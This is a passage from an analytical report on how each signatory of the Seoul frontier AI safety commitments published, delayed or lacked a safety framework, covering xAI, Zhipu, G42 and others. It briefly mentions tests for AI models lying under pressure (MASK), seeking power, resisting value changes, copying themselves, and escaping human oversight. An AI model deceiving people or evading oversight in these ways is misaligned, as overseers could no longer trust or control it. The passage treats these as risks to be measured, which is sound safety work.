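Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, spoke for the company in the press release. He also directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco. He said the pledge showed that major AI companies agreed on basic safety standards and "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation." Hendrycks and IBM's Christina Montgomery were the only company representatives in the release to mention regulation. Musk supported California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large models that the governor vetoed, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI has otherwise been largely silent on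 policy.

xAI (2025) published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It met the deadline, but the draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". It therefore covered nothing that xAI had built or was building at the time, including Grok 3, which the company released a week later.

The draft's method was at least concrete. xAI would test a model on public benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and treat its safeguards as adequate only if the score stayed within a limit. The limits were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside each. For a test of practical virology, the example was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. A strong model could presumably pass only if its safeguards made it refuse or fail the questions.

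xAI gave an example limit of lying less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral ones. It also proposed testing whether a model values power for itself or resists changes to its values. Hendrycks had helped write several of the benchmarks, including MASK.

The draft also let xAI go ahead with a release if the expected benefits outweighed the risk on a particular benchmark. The draft's example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that helped defenders more than attackers.

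xAI had promised an updated version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that 10 May had passed without one, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. Çelebi also wrote that xAI had released the draft at the AI Seoul Summit in February, and the same mistake appears in the TechCrunch article quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. The February summit was the one in Paris. In July xAI released Grok 4, one of the most capable models of the time, without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025).

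xAI published the final version on 20 August 2025, six months after the Paris deadline. The framework now applied to current models, and xAI had replaced the placeholders with two limits (xAI, 2025). A model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK. xAI had developed the biology and chemistry test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

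Those limits were more definite than most companies', but neither was demanding in the way the pledge intended. The limit on restricted questions measures how reliably a model refuses, which is little guide to how dangerous it would be if someone got round the refusals. The limit on lying would allow a model that lied 49% of the time under pressure. xAI had also dropped the proposed tests for power-seeking and softened some promises. In February it had written that if it learned of an imminent threat it "would immediately notify" the police and other relevant agencies. By August it "may notify" them, if it decided this was warranted.

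xAI soon broke its new policy, according to The Information, which based its report on company documents. The model was Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that xAI released shortly after publishing the framework. AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies, had spotted the violation. Its head, Zach Stein-Perlman, accused xAI of trying to break the policy quietly. The episode supports Ben Garfinkel's case for the pledge, that published frameworks let outsiders judge the companies, because Stein-Perlman could hold xAI to terms it had written itself. But he had no way to make the company do anything about it.

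Two more versions followed, both written with the law in mind. In December 2025, xAI (2025) rewrote the framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. The new version kept the two limits and adopted the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Earlier versions had focused on events with more than 100 deaths or the same financial loss.

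xAI made a larger change in June 2026. Its new framework (xAI, 2026) took much of its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although xAI had signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. xAI promised a full risk assessment at least once a year, added harmful manipulation to the risks it considers, and promised to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. METR had found no such promise about development in the earlier framework, so on this point xAI has moved closer to the Seoul text.

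But xAI has dropped its numerical limits and now refers to thresholds and risk tiers without giving figures, although the Seoul pledge asks companies to set out their thresholds and give examples of what would cross them. Critics can therefore no longer compare a model with xAI's published limit, as Stein-Perlman did in 2025.

The loss matters most for cyberattacks. In 2025 xAI relied on ordinary refusals to prevent them, on the grounds that outside tests had placed its models below the level of a human professional. In June 2026 it wrote that frontier models acting as agents could already give attackers meaningful help with finding and exploiting weaknesses. It has since added safeguards, including filters and monitoring, but it has never published a numerical limit on its models' hacking ability.

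The institute's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade in July 2026. They considered evidence up to 3 June and cited only the August 2025 framework. They found some useful work on how an attack might unfold, but no tests of whether the model could do AI research and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI also had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. The reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked a breach to a release decision. The June framework addresses little of this. Its one short paragraph on governance mentions internal structures and legal reviews but names no responsible body.

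xAI has also changed hands. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced on 2 February 2026 that it was buying xAI, in a deal that Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, described as a prelude to SpaceX's stock market listing. xAI's parent group, which also owned the social network X, had billions of dollars in debt and faced growing regulatory scrutiny after Grok spread sexualised images, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

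SpaceX, which bought xAI, isn't on the Seoul list, and the pledge has no provision for a change of owner. In practice xAI has continued to act as the signatory, since it published the June 2026 framework in its own name. Musk controlled both companies before the sale, so the person ultimately responsible is the same. But any decision to hold back a model would now cost a much larger business with new shareholders to satisfy.

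### Inflection, IBM, Magic and NVIDIA

These four were still on the British government's list in June 2026, but none was among the nine leading developers that the Future of Life Institute assessed that July.

Most of the pledge's duties apply only to frontier AI, so these companies had mainly agreed to publish a framework. Inflection and IBM didn't publish one.

Inflection AI was the strangest of the original signatories. By the time it agreed to the pledge in May 2024, most of the people who had made it a frontier developer were working for Microsoft, another signatory. Inflection had built the chatbot Pi and trained large models of its own. In March, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and put Suleyman in charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products. What remained of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

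Inflection's third founder, Reid Hoffman, spoke for the company in the press release and called the commitments a crucial step. In the next paragraph, an unnamed speaker, possibly also Hoffman, looks forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" at the French summit. In 2025, METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* included Inflection among the signatories without a framework, and the company still had none in METR's December 2025 count.

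IBM failed in a different way, by answering the pledge with a summary of the rules for the use of AI that it has had for years. It is a large, stable company that makes its own language models, mostly modest ones for business customers. METR didn't accept the summary as a safety framework, because it wasn't about managing severe risks, and didn't include IBM in the December 2025 count either.

IBM might fairly argue that a company making modest business tools has no severe risks to manage, but it could have made that case in a page or two, with a threshold its models were nowhere near. If IBM thought the pledge didn't apply to it, it's unclear why it signed. Signing took almost no effort and put the company on a list with OpenAI and Google.

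Magic is much smaller than IBM but took the commitments more seriously. It published its AGI Readiness Policy in 2024, before it joined the signatories in February 2025, so like Anthropic it was already doing what it agreed to do. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

Magic's policy covers cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, models that copy themselves and keep themselves running, and possibly help with biological weapons. Magic would require strong safeguards for a model that let a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent. The company had not yet written the detailed tests but promised to do so before deploying frontier coding models. METR found conditions for halting development in the policy but none for halting deployment, while Amazon's policy has the reverse. Magic's policy is mostly a plan for a model that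 doesn't exist yet, but it would matter a good deal if Magic reached the frontier, because the company builds systems to automate programming and research.

NVIDIA is important to frontier AI because of its chips, but the commitments don't cover chip sales. They do cover NVIDIA's own models, such as the open-weight Nemotron family, which are a sideline for the company.

NVIDIA had published a Frontier AI Risk Assessment by March 2025, when METR (2025) linked to it. NVIDIA rates a model's risk by its abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. It considers manipulation and unlawful discrimination on a large scale, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. METR found no capability thresholds, no conditions for halting deployment and no timetable for testing. The lack of thresholds is the most serious omission, because most of the pledge depends on them.

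NVIDIA also joined the White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles in 2026, which makes it a more active signatory than Inflection, IBM or Magic. Its framework lacks the thresholds needed to determine which models it would refuse to release.

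## Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, the Chinese signatories

Three Chinese companies have agreed to the commitments. Zhipu AI was an original signatory in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. None of the three has published the safety framework it promised. The Chinese government attended all three summits but did not join any of the agreements that governments made in Seoul.

### Zhipu and the "world first"

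Zhipu began as a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing and became a company in 2019. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is its chief scientist, and Zhang Peng is its chief executive. Its main product is the GLM family of language models, many of them open-weight. Since 2025 the company has called itself Z.ai, the name used in recent assessments.

Alibaba, Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi had invested in Zhipu by the time it signed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI summit secures safety commitments from 16 companies*. Alibaba and Tencent also back MiniMax, according to MLex. Neither joined the pledge, which applies only to its signatories, so their investments give them no duties under it.

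In its press release of 21 May 2024, the UK government called the Seoul announcement a "world-first". Rishi Sunak said that leading developers from such different regions had never before made the same safety commitments. The claim depended heavily on Zhipu. Earlier pledges had also included companies from different countries, since Mistral had joined the testing statement at Bletchley and Cohere had made the White House commitments, but no Chinese company had done either. British officials emphasised China's inclusion, mentioning it in the release's opening summary and later noting that the list included companies from "the US and China, the world's two biggest AI powers".

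In the same release, Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads an AI research institute at Tsinghua, welcomed commitments by "Chinese, American and international firms", although Zhipu was the only Chinese firm among them. Four people from Chinese organisations, including Zhang Peng, endorsed the pledge there, but no Chinese official did.

In a short, general statement, Zhang Peng said that AGI could transform many parts of life and that developers therefore had a crucial responsibility to make it safe. He said the priority should be strong safety measures that "align AI systems with human values and ethical standards". He was the only company representative in the release to mention AGI. He didn't mention thresholds, a safety framework or holding back a dangerous model, all of which his company had just promised. Several of the American executives didn't mention them either.

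In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, found that he was the only chief executive among the nine developers it assessed who had signed it.

### The Chinese government at the three summits

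| Document | Date | Did China attend the session? | Did China join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Yes | Yes |

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed to work together on the risks of frontier AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), describes it as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

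Britain left China off the list of "like-minded" participants for the summit's second day, and China's delegate was missing from the official handshakes and group photograph. A day later, China's science ministry said its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the second day's ministerial meeting (The Japan Times, 2023). Britain declined to explain why it hadn't listed China. China was not part of the statement on testing new models that governments and nine companies produced on the day of the meeting.

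The organisers kept a similar arrangement in Seoul, inviting China only to the ministers' meeting, as CSIS noted. Before the summit, a South Korean presidential official told reporters that China would miss the leaders' virtual session, where leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names its backers as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China's absence from this list is not evidence that it refused to back the declaration, because it was not invited to that session.

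China attended the ministers' session on 22 May but isn't one of the 27 countries that backed the ministers' statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments there.

Neither China nor the hosts seem to have explained this. Parts of the text may have put Beijing off. In it, ministers recognised a growing role for themselves in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models built in their countries, and planned to share practices and test data through AI safety institutes, which China didn't have at the time. Or the hosts may have settled the text with other governments without giving China a chance to discuss it. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

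At the Paris summit, China's government, which had not signed the Seoul documents, signed the main statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States declined, as did Britain, whose government keeps the list of signatories to the Seoul commitments. The Paris statement was much more about access to AI and its effects on society than about thresholds for severe risk, so China's signature does not show that it had accepted the Seoul agenda.

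### What the pledge means when the home government abstains

Of the countries where the original signatories are based, only China joined neither of the Seoul documents. The United States, Canada, France and South Korea backed both, and the United Arab Emirates backed the ministers' statement.

The pledge is a voluntary promise by companies, so Zhipu did not need any government's approval to make it. The Chinese government doesn't appear to have objected. China Daily (2024), a state-owned newspaper, reported the pledge approvingly and listed China first among the places the companies came from. A single news report is weak evidence of official policy, but a Chinese company would probably not have signed a document announced by two foreign governments if it expected trouble at home.

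China's abstention matters more when a company has to carry out its commitments, because it may then consult its home government on thresholds. The ministers in Seoul said they would work with companies to identify thresholds for severe risk, aiming to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Their examples included a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that can escape human oversight. An American or Korean company could treat this as its own government's view of what counts as severe. Zhipu could ask Chinese officials for advice, but those officials had not agreed to any of it.

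It is also unclear who would press a Chinese company to keep its word. British ministers have little influence over a company in Beijing, and the Chinese government has no public stake in a pledge that isn't its own. Signatories based elsewhere differ only in degree, since Britain hasn't penalised any signatory for falling short.

Although Beijing abstained in Seoul, it has shown concern about the risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how far official thinking has moved. In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that the country needed early risk warning and emergency response systems for AI. An official but non-binding AI safety framework, first published by a national standards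 committee in September 2024, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, two of the main concerns behind the Seoul pledge.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's binding rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes, and they urge regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk. A company that offers a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must register its model with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. The company has to show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A recommended national standard from April 2025 sets out 31 categories of risk in much the same areas.

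Chinese signatories already have a regulator that can stop a release, which most American signatories did not have in 2024. But that regulator doesn't check for the dangers the companies pledged to limit, so a company can obey Chinese law without keeping its Seoul commitments.

### MiniMax and 01.AI

MiniMax was a start-up when it joined the commitments in February 2025, a month after releasing its first large open-weight models. Yan Junjie, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had co-founded it in 2021. The company has since released several more open-weight language models. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, a day after Zhipu. Both companies now have outside shareholders who would bear part of the cost if either held back a model.

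01.AI was founded by Kai-fu Lee, a Taiwanese investor and former executive at Google and Microsoft. Its Yi models attracted a lot of attention in 2023 and 2024, but in January 2025 Lee said the company would stop trying to train the very largest models. Much of the team doing that work moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Within months 01.AI was selling business software built on models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, which isn't a signatory.

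01.AI joined a pledge about frontier models roughly a month after it gave up trying to build them. Inflection was in a similar position when it signed. 01.AI may have decided to join before it changed its plans, or it may have seen the pledge as easy publicity, since a company with no frontier models has few duties under it.

01.AI may still have some of those duties. Signatories promise to assess the risks of "their" frontier models or systems before deploying them, and a product built on another developer's frontier model might count as such a system. If so, 01.AI should be checking DeepSeek's models against its own thresholds. Otherwise, a signatory could sell a dangerous model without breaking the commitments, as long as another developer had trained it. The commitments leave this open, and 01.AI has never published a framework that might settle it for its own products.

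### The American trade restrictions on Zhipu

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to its Entity List, which bars exporters from sending them American technology without a licence. The department said it did this because Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu rejected the claim at the time and, according to the Future of Life Institute, still publicly denies military ties.

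The listing doesn't seem to have affected Zhipu's place in the pledge. The British government kept Zhipu when it updated its list of signatories about three weeks later. It also added two more Chinese companies and NVIDIA, whose most advanced chips Zhipu could no longer buy without a licence. The commitments have no rule about sanctions or military work, so there was no formal reason to remove anyone.

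The listing may have made Zhipu less willing to publish a safety framework. These frameworks describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and, often, how close its models are to having them. A company that the US government had just accused of helping the Chinese military might not want to publish a document about weapons and cyberattacks.

The evidence is against this as the main explanation. MiniMax and 01.AI haven't published frameworks either, and they were not part of the January 2025 listing. Zhipu has also continued to deal with foreign organisations on safety. In 2026 it answered a detailed questionnaire from the US-based Future of Life Institute, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond.

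### The missing frameworks

Zhipu had about nine months to publish a framework before the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI had three days, so it would be harsh to blame them for missing that deadline. But none of the three had published a framework by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The institute confirmed in July 2026, using evidence up to early June, that Zhipu still had no framework. It didn't assess MiniMax or 01.AI. None of the three appears to have published a framework since.

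Zhipu does disclose some of its safety work. These are the most relevant answers it gave the institute:

| Question | Zhipu's answer |
|---|---|
| Has the company published a safety framework? | No |
| Does a written policy oblige it to tell the authorities if a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk? | Yes, it must tell a regulator |
| Does it have a technical safety team? | Yes, a "Safety Center" with ten or more technical staff who work on product safety |
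| Did it release the same version of its latest flagship model that it had tested? | Yes |
| Before release, did it train the model to excel at dangerous tasks, to see what it could do? | Yes, but only for deception and acting autonomously |
| Does it have a plan for keeping AGI under control? | Yes, but unpublished |
| Which of five emergency measures has it put in place? | All five, including a full drill in the past year |

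Zhipu says it has a written policy for notifying a regulator of unacceptable risk, which the institute defined as a level that would rule out deployment under the company's own safety framework. Yet Zhipu has published neither the framework nor the limit. Either it has internal thresholds that it hasn't shared, or the policy depends on a limit that nobody has written down. If the thresholds exist, Zhipu could easily meet much of its promise by publishing them. On paper, its policy is stricter than that of OpenAI, which told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify anyone.

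Zhipu's answer about dangerous tasks is more worrying. Companies train a model on such tasks to find out how much harm it could do if someone were determined to misuse it. The test is particularly important for Zhipu because anyone can download its open-weight models and train them further. Zhipu says it didn't run the test for biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, the risks most published frameworks concentrate on.

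Zhipu says it can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours and quickly restrict what a model can do. These emergency measures are useful for the services Zhipu runs itself, but it can't apply them to copies that other people have downloaded.

Zhipu told the institute that it hasn't published its plan for controlling AGI because the field is changing quickly and many uncertainties remain. Both points are true, but they are a poor reason for a signatory not to publish, because the Seoul pledge lets companies revise what they have published.

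These are the company's own claims, and the institute's reviewers weren't persuaded by all of them. They found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful preparation for incidents. But they gave it a failing grade for risk assessment and said its marks for safety frameworks largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than its own initiative. One reviewer wrote that leaving everything to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks.

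The Chinese signatories have had a model to follow since July 2025, when Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI published a framework for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", at which a developer might have to stop developing or releasing a model. It includes thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The framework is very close to what the Seoul pledge asks for, and it is written in terms that Chinese regulators were already using.

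There are also plenty of tests to draw on. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, examined fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It rated two of them as high risk, and one of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. Zhang and colleagues cite the report as part of a broader official interest in AI security.

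The three companies' silence looks more like ordinary industry practice than a decision about Seoul. Of thirteen Chinese developers that Concordia AI surveyed, only three had published results from their risk evaluations. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, which commit companies to safety assessments and red-teaming but don't require them to publish thresholds at which they would stop. The Seoul pledge is therefore their only promise to publish such thresholds.

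## G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, the Emirati signatories

Both Emirati signatories are based in Abu Dhabi and have close ties to the state. G42 published a detailed safety framework four days before the Paris summit, but the Technology Innovation Institute hasn't published one.

### Two signatories and one state

G42 is an Abu Dhabi holding company founded in 2018, with businesses in data centres, cloud computing, health care and language models. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, according to Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*. He is also a brother of the country's president. G42 built its best-known model, Jais, which works in Arabic and English, with the American chip maker Cerebras and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

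The Abu Dhabi government wholly owns the Technology Innovation Institute, the applied research arm of its Advanced Technology Research Council. The institute publishes the Falcon open-weight models. Falcon 180B was one of the largest open-weight models when it was released in September 2023.

The Seoul commitments seem to be written for private companies that consult a separate government about their thresholds. In Abu Dhabi, the institute would be consulting its owner, and G42 would be consulting a government whose national security adviser is also G42's chairman.

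This could make a promise stronger, because an owner with Sheikh Tahnoun's powers could stop a dangerous model with one decision, and a national security adviser has professional reasons to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks. But nobody in the arrangement is independent. The UAE also wants AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to support half of federal government operations within two years, according to The National's *G42 and Microsoft deepen partnership* (2026), and a G42 company sells a platform for building them. If a British minister thought G42 had broken its promise, they would have to raise it with a foreign state that owns, regulates and buys from the industry.

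Microsoft is the one outsider with a seat at G42. It owns a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, was to join the board as part of that deal. Microsoft is also a Seoul signatory, but it earns money from selling AI with G42, so it is not a disinterested inspector.

### Microsoft, Huawei and the months before Seoul

In November 2023 the New York Times reported on G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei, the equipment maker under American sanctions. Weeks later G42 announced it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers. Lim recounts that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE's G42 in pivot from China* (2024) reports that one American lawmaker had called for sanctions on G42.

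Microsoft followed with a $1.5 billion investment in G42 on 16 April 2024, five weeks before the Seoul summit. Both companies and the press give that figure. The $15.2 billion that The National mentions is Microsoft's AI investment in the whole UAE.

Microsoft (2024) said a "first-of-its-kind binding agreement" backed the deal and gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about secure and responsible AI development. The agreement's name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, is misleading because the parties are G42 and Microsoft, though both governments were consulted closely on the text.

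G42's concessions on China became public mostly through the press. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024), the Financial Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure, and Bloomberg reported that G42 had reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence in China. G42 was also selling its stakes in Chinese companies in return for assured access to American technology such as NVIDIA's chips.

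### Was the signature meant for Washington?

G42's signature was plausibly part of the same campaign. The company had just given binding assurances about responsible AI, so a voluntary pledge on the same subject added little to its obligations. It also had a strong motive to look trustworthy. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes the UAE as a "swing state" between the United States and China that Washington hoped to win over with conditional offers of computing power.

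Later events also fit this reading. G42 published its safety framework about three weeks after the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to the Emirates. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Peng Xiao as saying in January 2026 that G42 had spent over two years establishing "a solid track record" with its American partners, a period that includes the Seoul summit.

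The evidence is all circumstantial, though, and some of it suggests otherwise. Washington's demands on G42 concerned hardware, investments and control of chips, none of which the pledge covers. A month after Seoul, the White House adviser Tarun Chhabra called Microsoft's deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, and Lim's account of his remarks doesn't mention the pledge. The Chinese company Zhipu also signed, so signing was an odd way to show distance from China. The institute signed too, though it had no comparable dispute to settle, and the organisers were looking for companies from the Gulf anyway.

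G42 did not give alignment with Washington as a reason for signing. In the UK government's press release, its technology chief, Kiril Evtimov, said that committing to safety frameworks would safeguard the company's "technological advancements". He also praised international collaboration but named no country. Alignment with Washington was probably one of several motives, and signing was a small part of that alignment.

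In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026). G42 has voluntarily set up a system to track how customers use its computing clusters. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, welcomed the system as assurance that the clusters weren't being used to break American law. G42 executives have also held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies to keep access to chips after April 2027, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by The Next Web. Such a sale wouldn't change G42's home government under the pledge as long as its headquarters stayed in Abu Dhabi.

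### G42's framework

G42 announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025. It worked on the document with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk.

The framework has two thresholds. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause "critical damage", which G42 leaves vague. G42's summary mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions. The framework has no threshold for chemical or nuclear weapons, although at one level of safeguards G42 promises that users won't reliably get advice on them.

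G42 tests its models with public and in-house benchmarks and looks more closely if these can't rule out a dangerous ability. It may also test models in the language they were built for, such as Arabic or Hindi, which matters because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages.

If a G42 model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that is "definitively below" a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This is sensible for a company whose models trail the leading ones, since it avoids expensive tests with obvious results. It would work less well for specialised tools that design biological molecules, because general benchmarks may miss what they can do. G42 acknowledges that there is less research on evaluating these tools. It has more reason than most signatories to care about them, because its subsidiary M42 does genomic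 research.

A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which G42 divides into four levels for misuse and four for theft:

| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond ordinary safeguards | Nothing beyond ordinary security; open release is possible |
| 2 | Even a determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to get the weights |
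| 3 | Resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | Resists concerted theft attempts with state support |
| 4 | Resists concerted attempts at misuse with state support | Resists concerted theft attempts with state support |

G42's top two levels of protection against theft are nearly identical in METR's extracts. It is also unclear what would trigger them, because the company plans to define a more advanced threshold only after a model has reached one of the existing ones.

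If G42 can't provide the necessary protection against theft, it must pause further development of the model's abilities. If it can't provide the necessary protection against misuse, it must "restrict" deployment. That is weaker than the Seoul promise not to deploy such a model at all, since a company can restrict a model and still sell it to selected customers.

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all this. Its four members are all G42 executives: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. They review G42's most capable models, investigate possible breaches and report serious ones to the company's executive committee, which also approves changes to the framework. The board's listed duties don't include blocking a release. G42 also promised an annual external review and annual transparency reports, the first of which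 would have been due by early 2026.

G42's framework compares well with those of other companies. METR's December 2025 comparison checked twelve frameworks for nine elements. Six had all nine, and G42's was the only one of the six from outside the United States. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%), and second on governance with 38%. The median overall score was 18%.

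The ranking needs some caution because the researchers produced it at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework, as they disclose in a footnote. A company that gets such help is likely to include what its scorers look for. The researchers also scored only what companies had written, so a high score isn't evidence that G42 follows its own rules.

### The institute's missing framework

The institute was on METR's 2025 list of signatories without a framework. Stelling and colleagues also name it as one of six signatories that had not published one "despite their commitments", in a paper that refers to events of February 2026, a year after the deadline. There is no sign that the institute has published a framework since.

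Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, said in the UK government's press release that the institute was "committed to open source its large language models". The Seoul pledge, made at the same time, might later require it to withhold a model. The institute would use a safety framework to explain which promise takes priority. Meta faced the same conflict and at least set out thresholds at which it would not release a model.

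The institute could reasonably point out that its recent models are too weak to be dangerous, but that would make a framework easy to write. G42's shortcut for weaker models would fit the institute almost exactly, and the two organisations are in the same city. Limited resources are a poor excuse for a state institute that can afford to train its own language models, particularly when Magic, a much smaller organisation, has published a policy.

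### What they train in 2026

Neither signatory is near the frontier. The institute has moved towards small, efficient models that run on modest hardware. Its Falcon-H1 family, released in 2025, goes up to 34 billion parameters, and Falcon H1R, a reasoning model from January 2026, has 7 billion. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion. A difference that large usually affects capability, though size isn't the only factor.

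G42's own models are also modest. K2 Think, a reasoning model it released with the Abu Dhabi university in September 2025, has 32 billion parameters. The developers built it on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so G42 was evidently still willing to use Chinese models after cutting ties with Chinese suppliers. Much of G42's business in 2026 is supplying AI to governments and companies. In July it linked its agent platform to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and in November it signed an agreement with OpenAI and Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, according to Gnana (2026), in *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*.

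G42 has far more computing power than its models would lead one to expect. In *Could G42 become a frontier AI developer?*, the blogger miclchen describes a cluster in Buffalo, New York, with over 9,000 AMD chips, and notes that G42 trained Jais on clusters in the United States. Some of G42's other chips are for cloud customers, so they don't necessarily help it train its own models. G42 is building its biggest project, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, for OpenAI (G42, 2025).

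If G42 reached the frontier, its framework would soon conflict with its public position on open models. In July 2026 it joined NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, and Peng Xiao said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). But G42 can't publish the weights of any model that needs level 2 protection against theft, because that level is meant to keep the weights away from malicious people.

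For now, G42 matters more to frontier AI as a builder of data centres than as a developer of models. OpenAI promised in Seoul to protect its models' unreleased weights. If it keeps such weights in Abu Dhabi, their safety will depend partly on G42's security. But G42 wrote its framework for its own models, and the Seoul pledge has no provision for companies that host other developers' models.

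## Naver and Samsung, the Korean signatories

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and two of its companies, Naver and Samsung, signed the commitments. In October 2023 the British government had invited Naver's Ha Jung-woo and Samsung's Cheun Kyung-whoon, who both ran AI research, to the earlier summit at Bletchley, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver, gov't to attend AI safety summit in Britain* (2023).

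Naver runs South Korea's biggest search portal and trains the HyperCLOVA X general-purpose language models, mainly for Korean speakers. Samsung Electronics makes phones, home appliances and chips, and much of its AI research goes into models small enough to run on its own devices. Naver published a safety framework within a month of the summit. Samsung published a document with the same title, but METR doesn't count it among the frameworks for severe risks.

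Neither company has a statement in the British press release, but Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, spoke to the summit by video. He said that "minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI must be a global conversation" (The Korea Times, *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*, 2024).

### Naver's framework of 2024

Naver published its framework on 17 June 2024, nearly eight months before the deadline. Among the original signatories that had no framework when they agreed to the pledge, it was the first to produce one.

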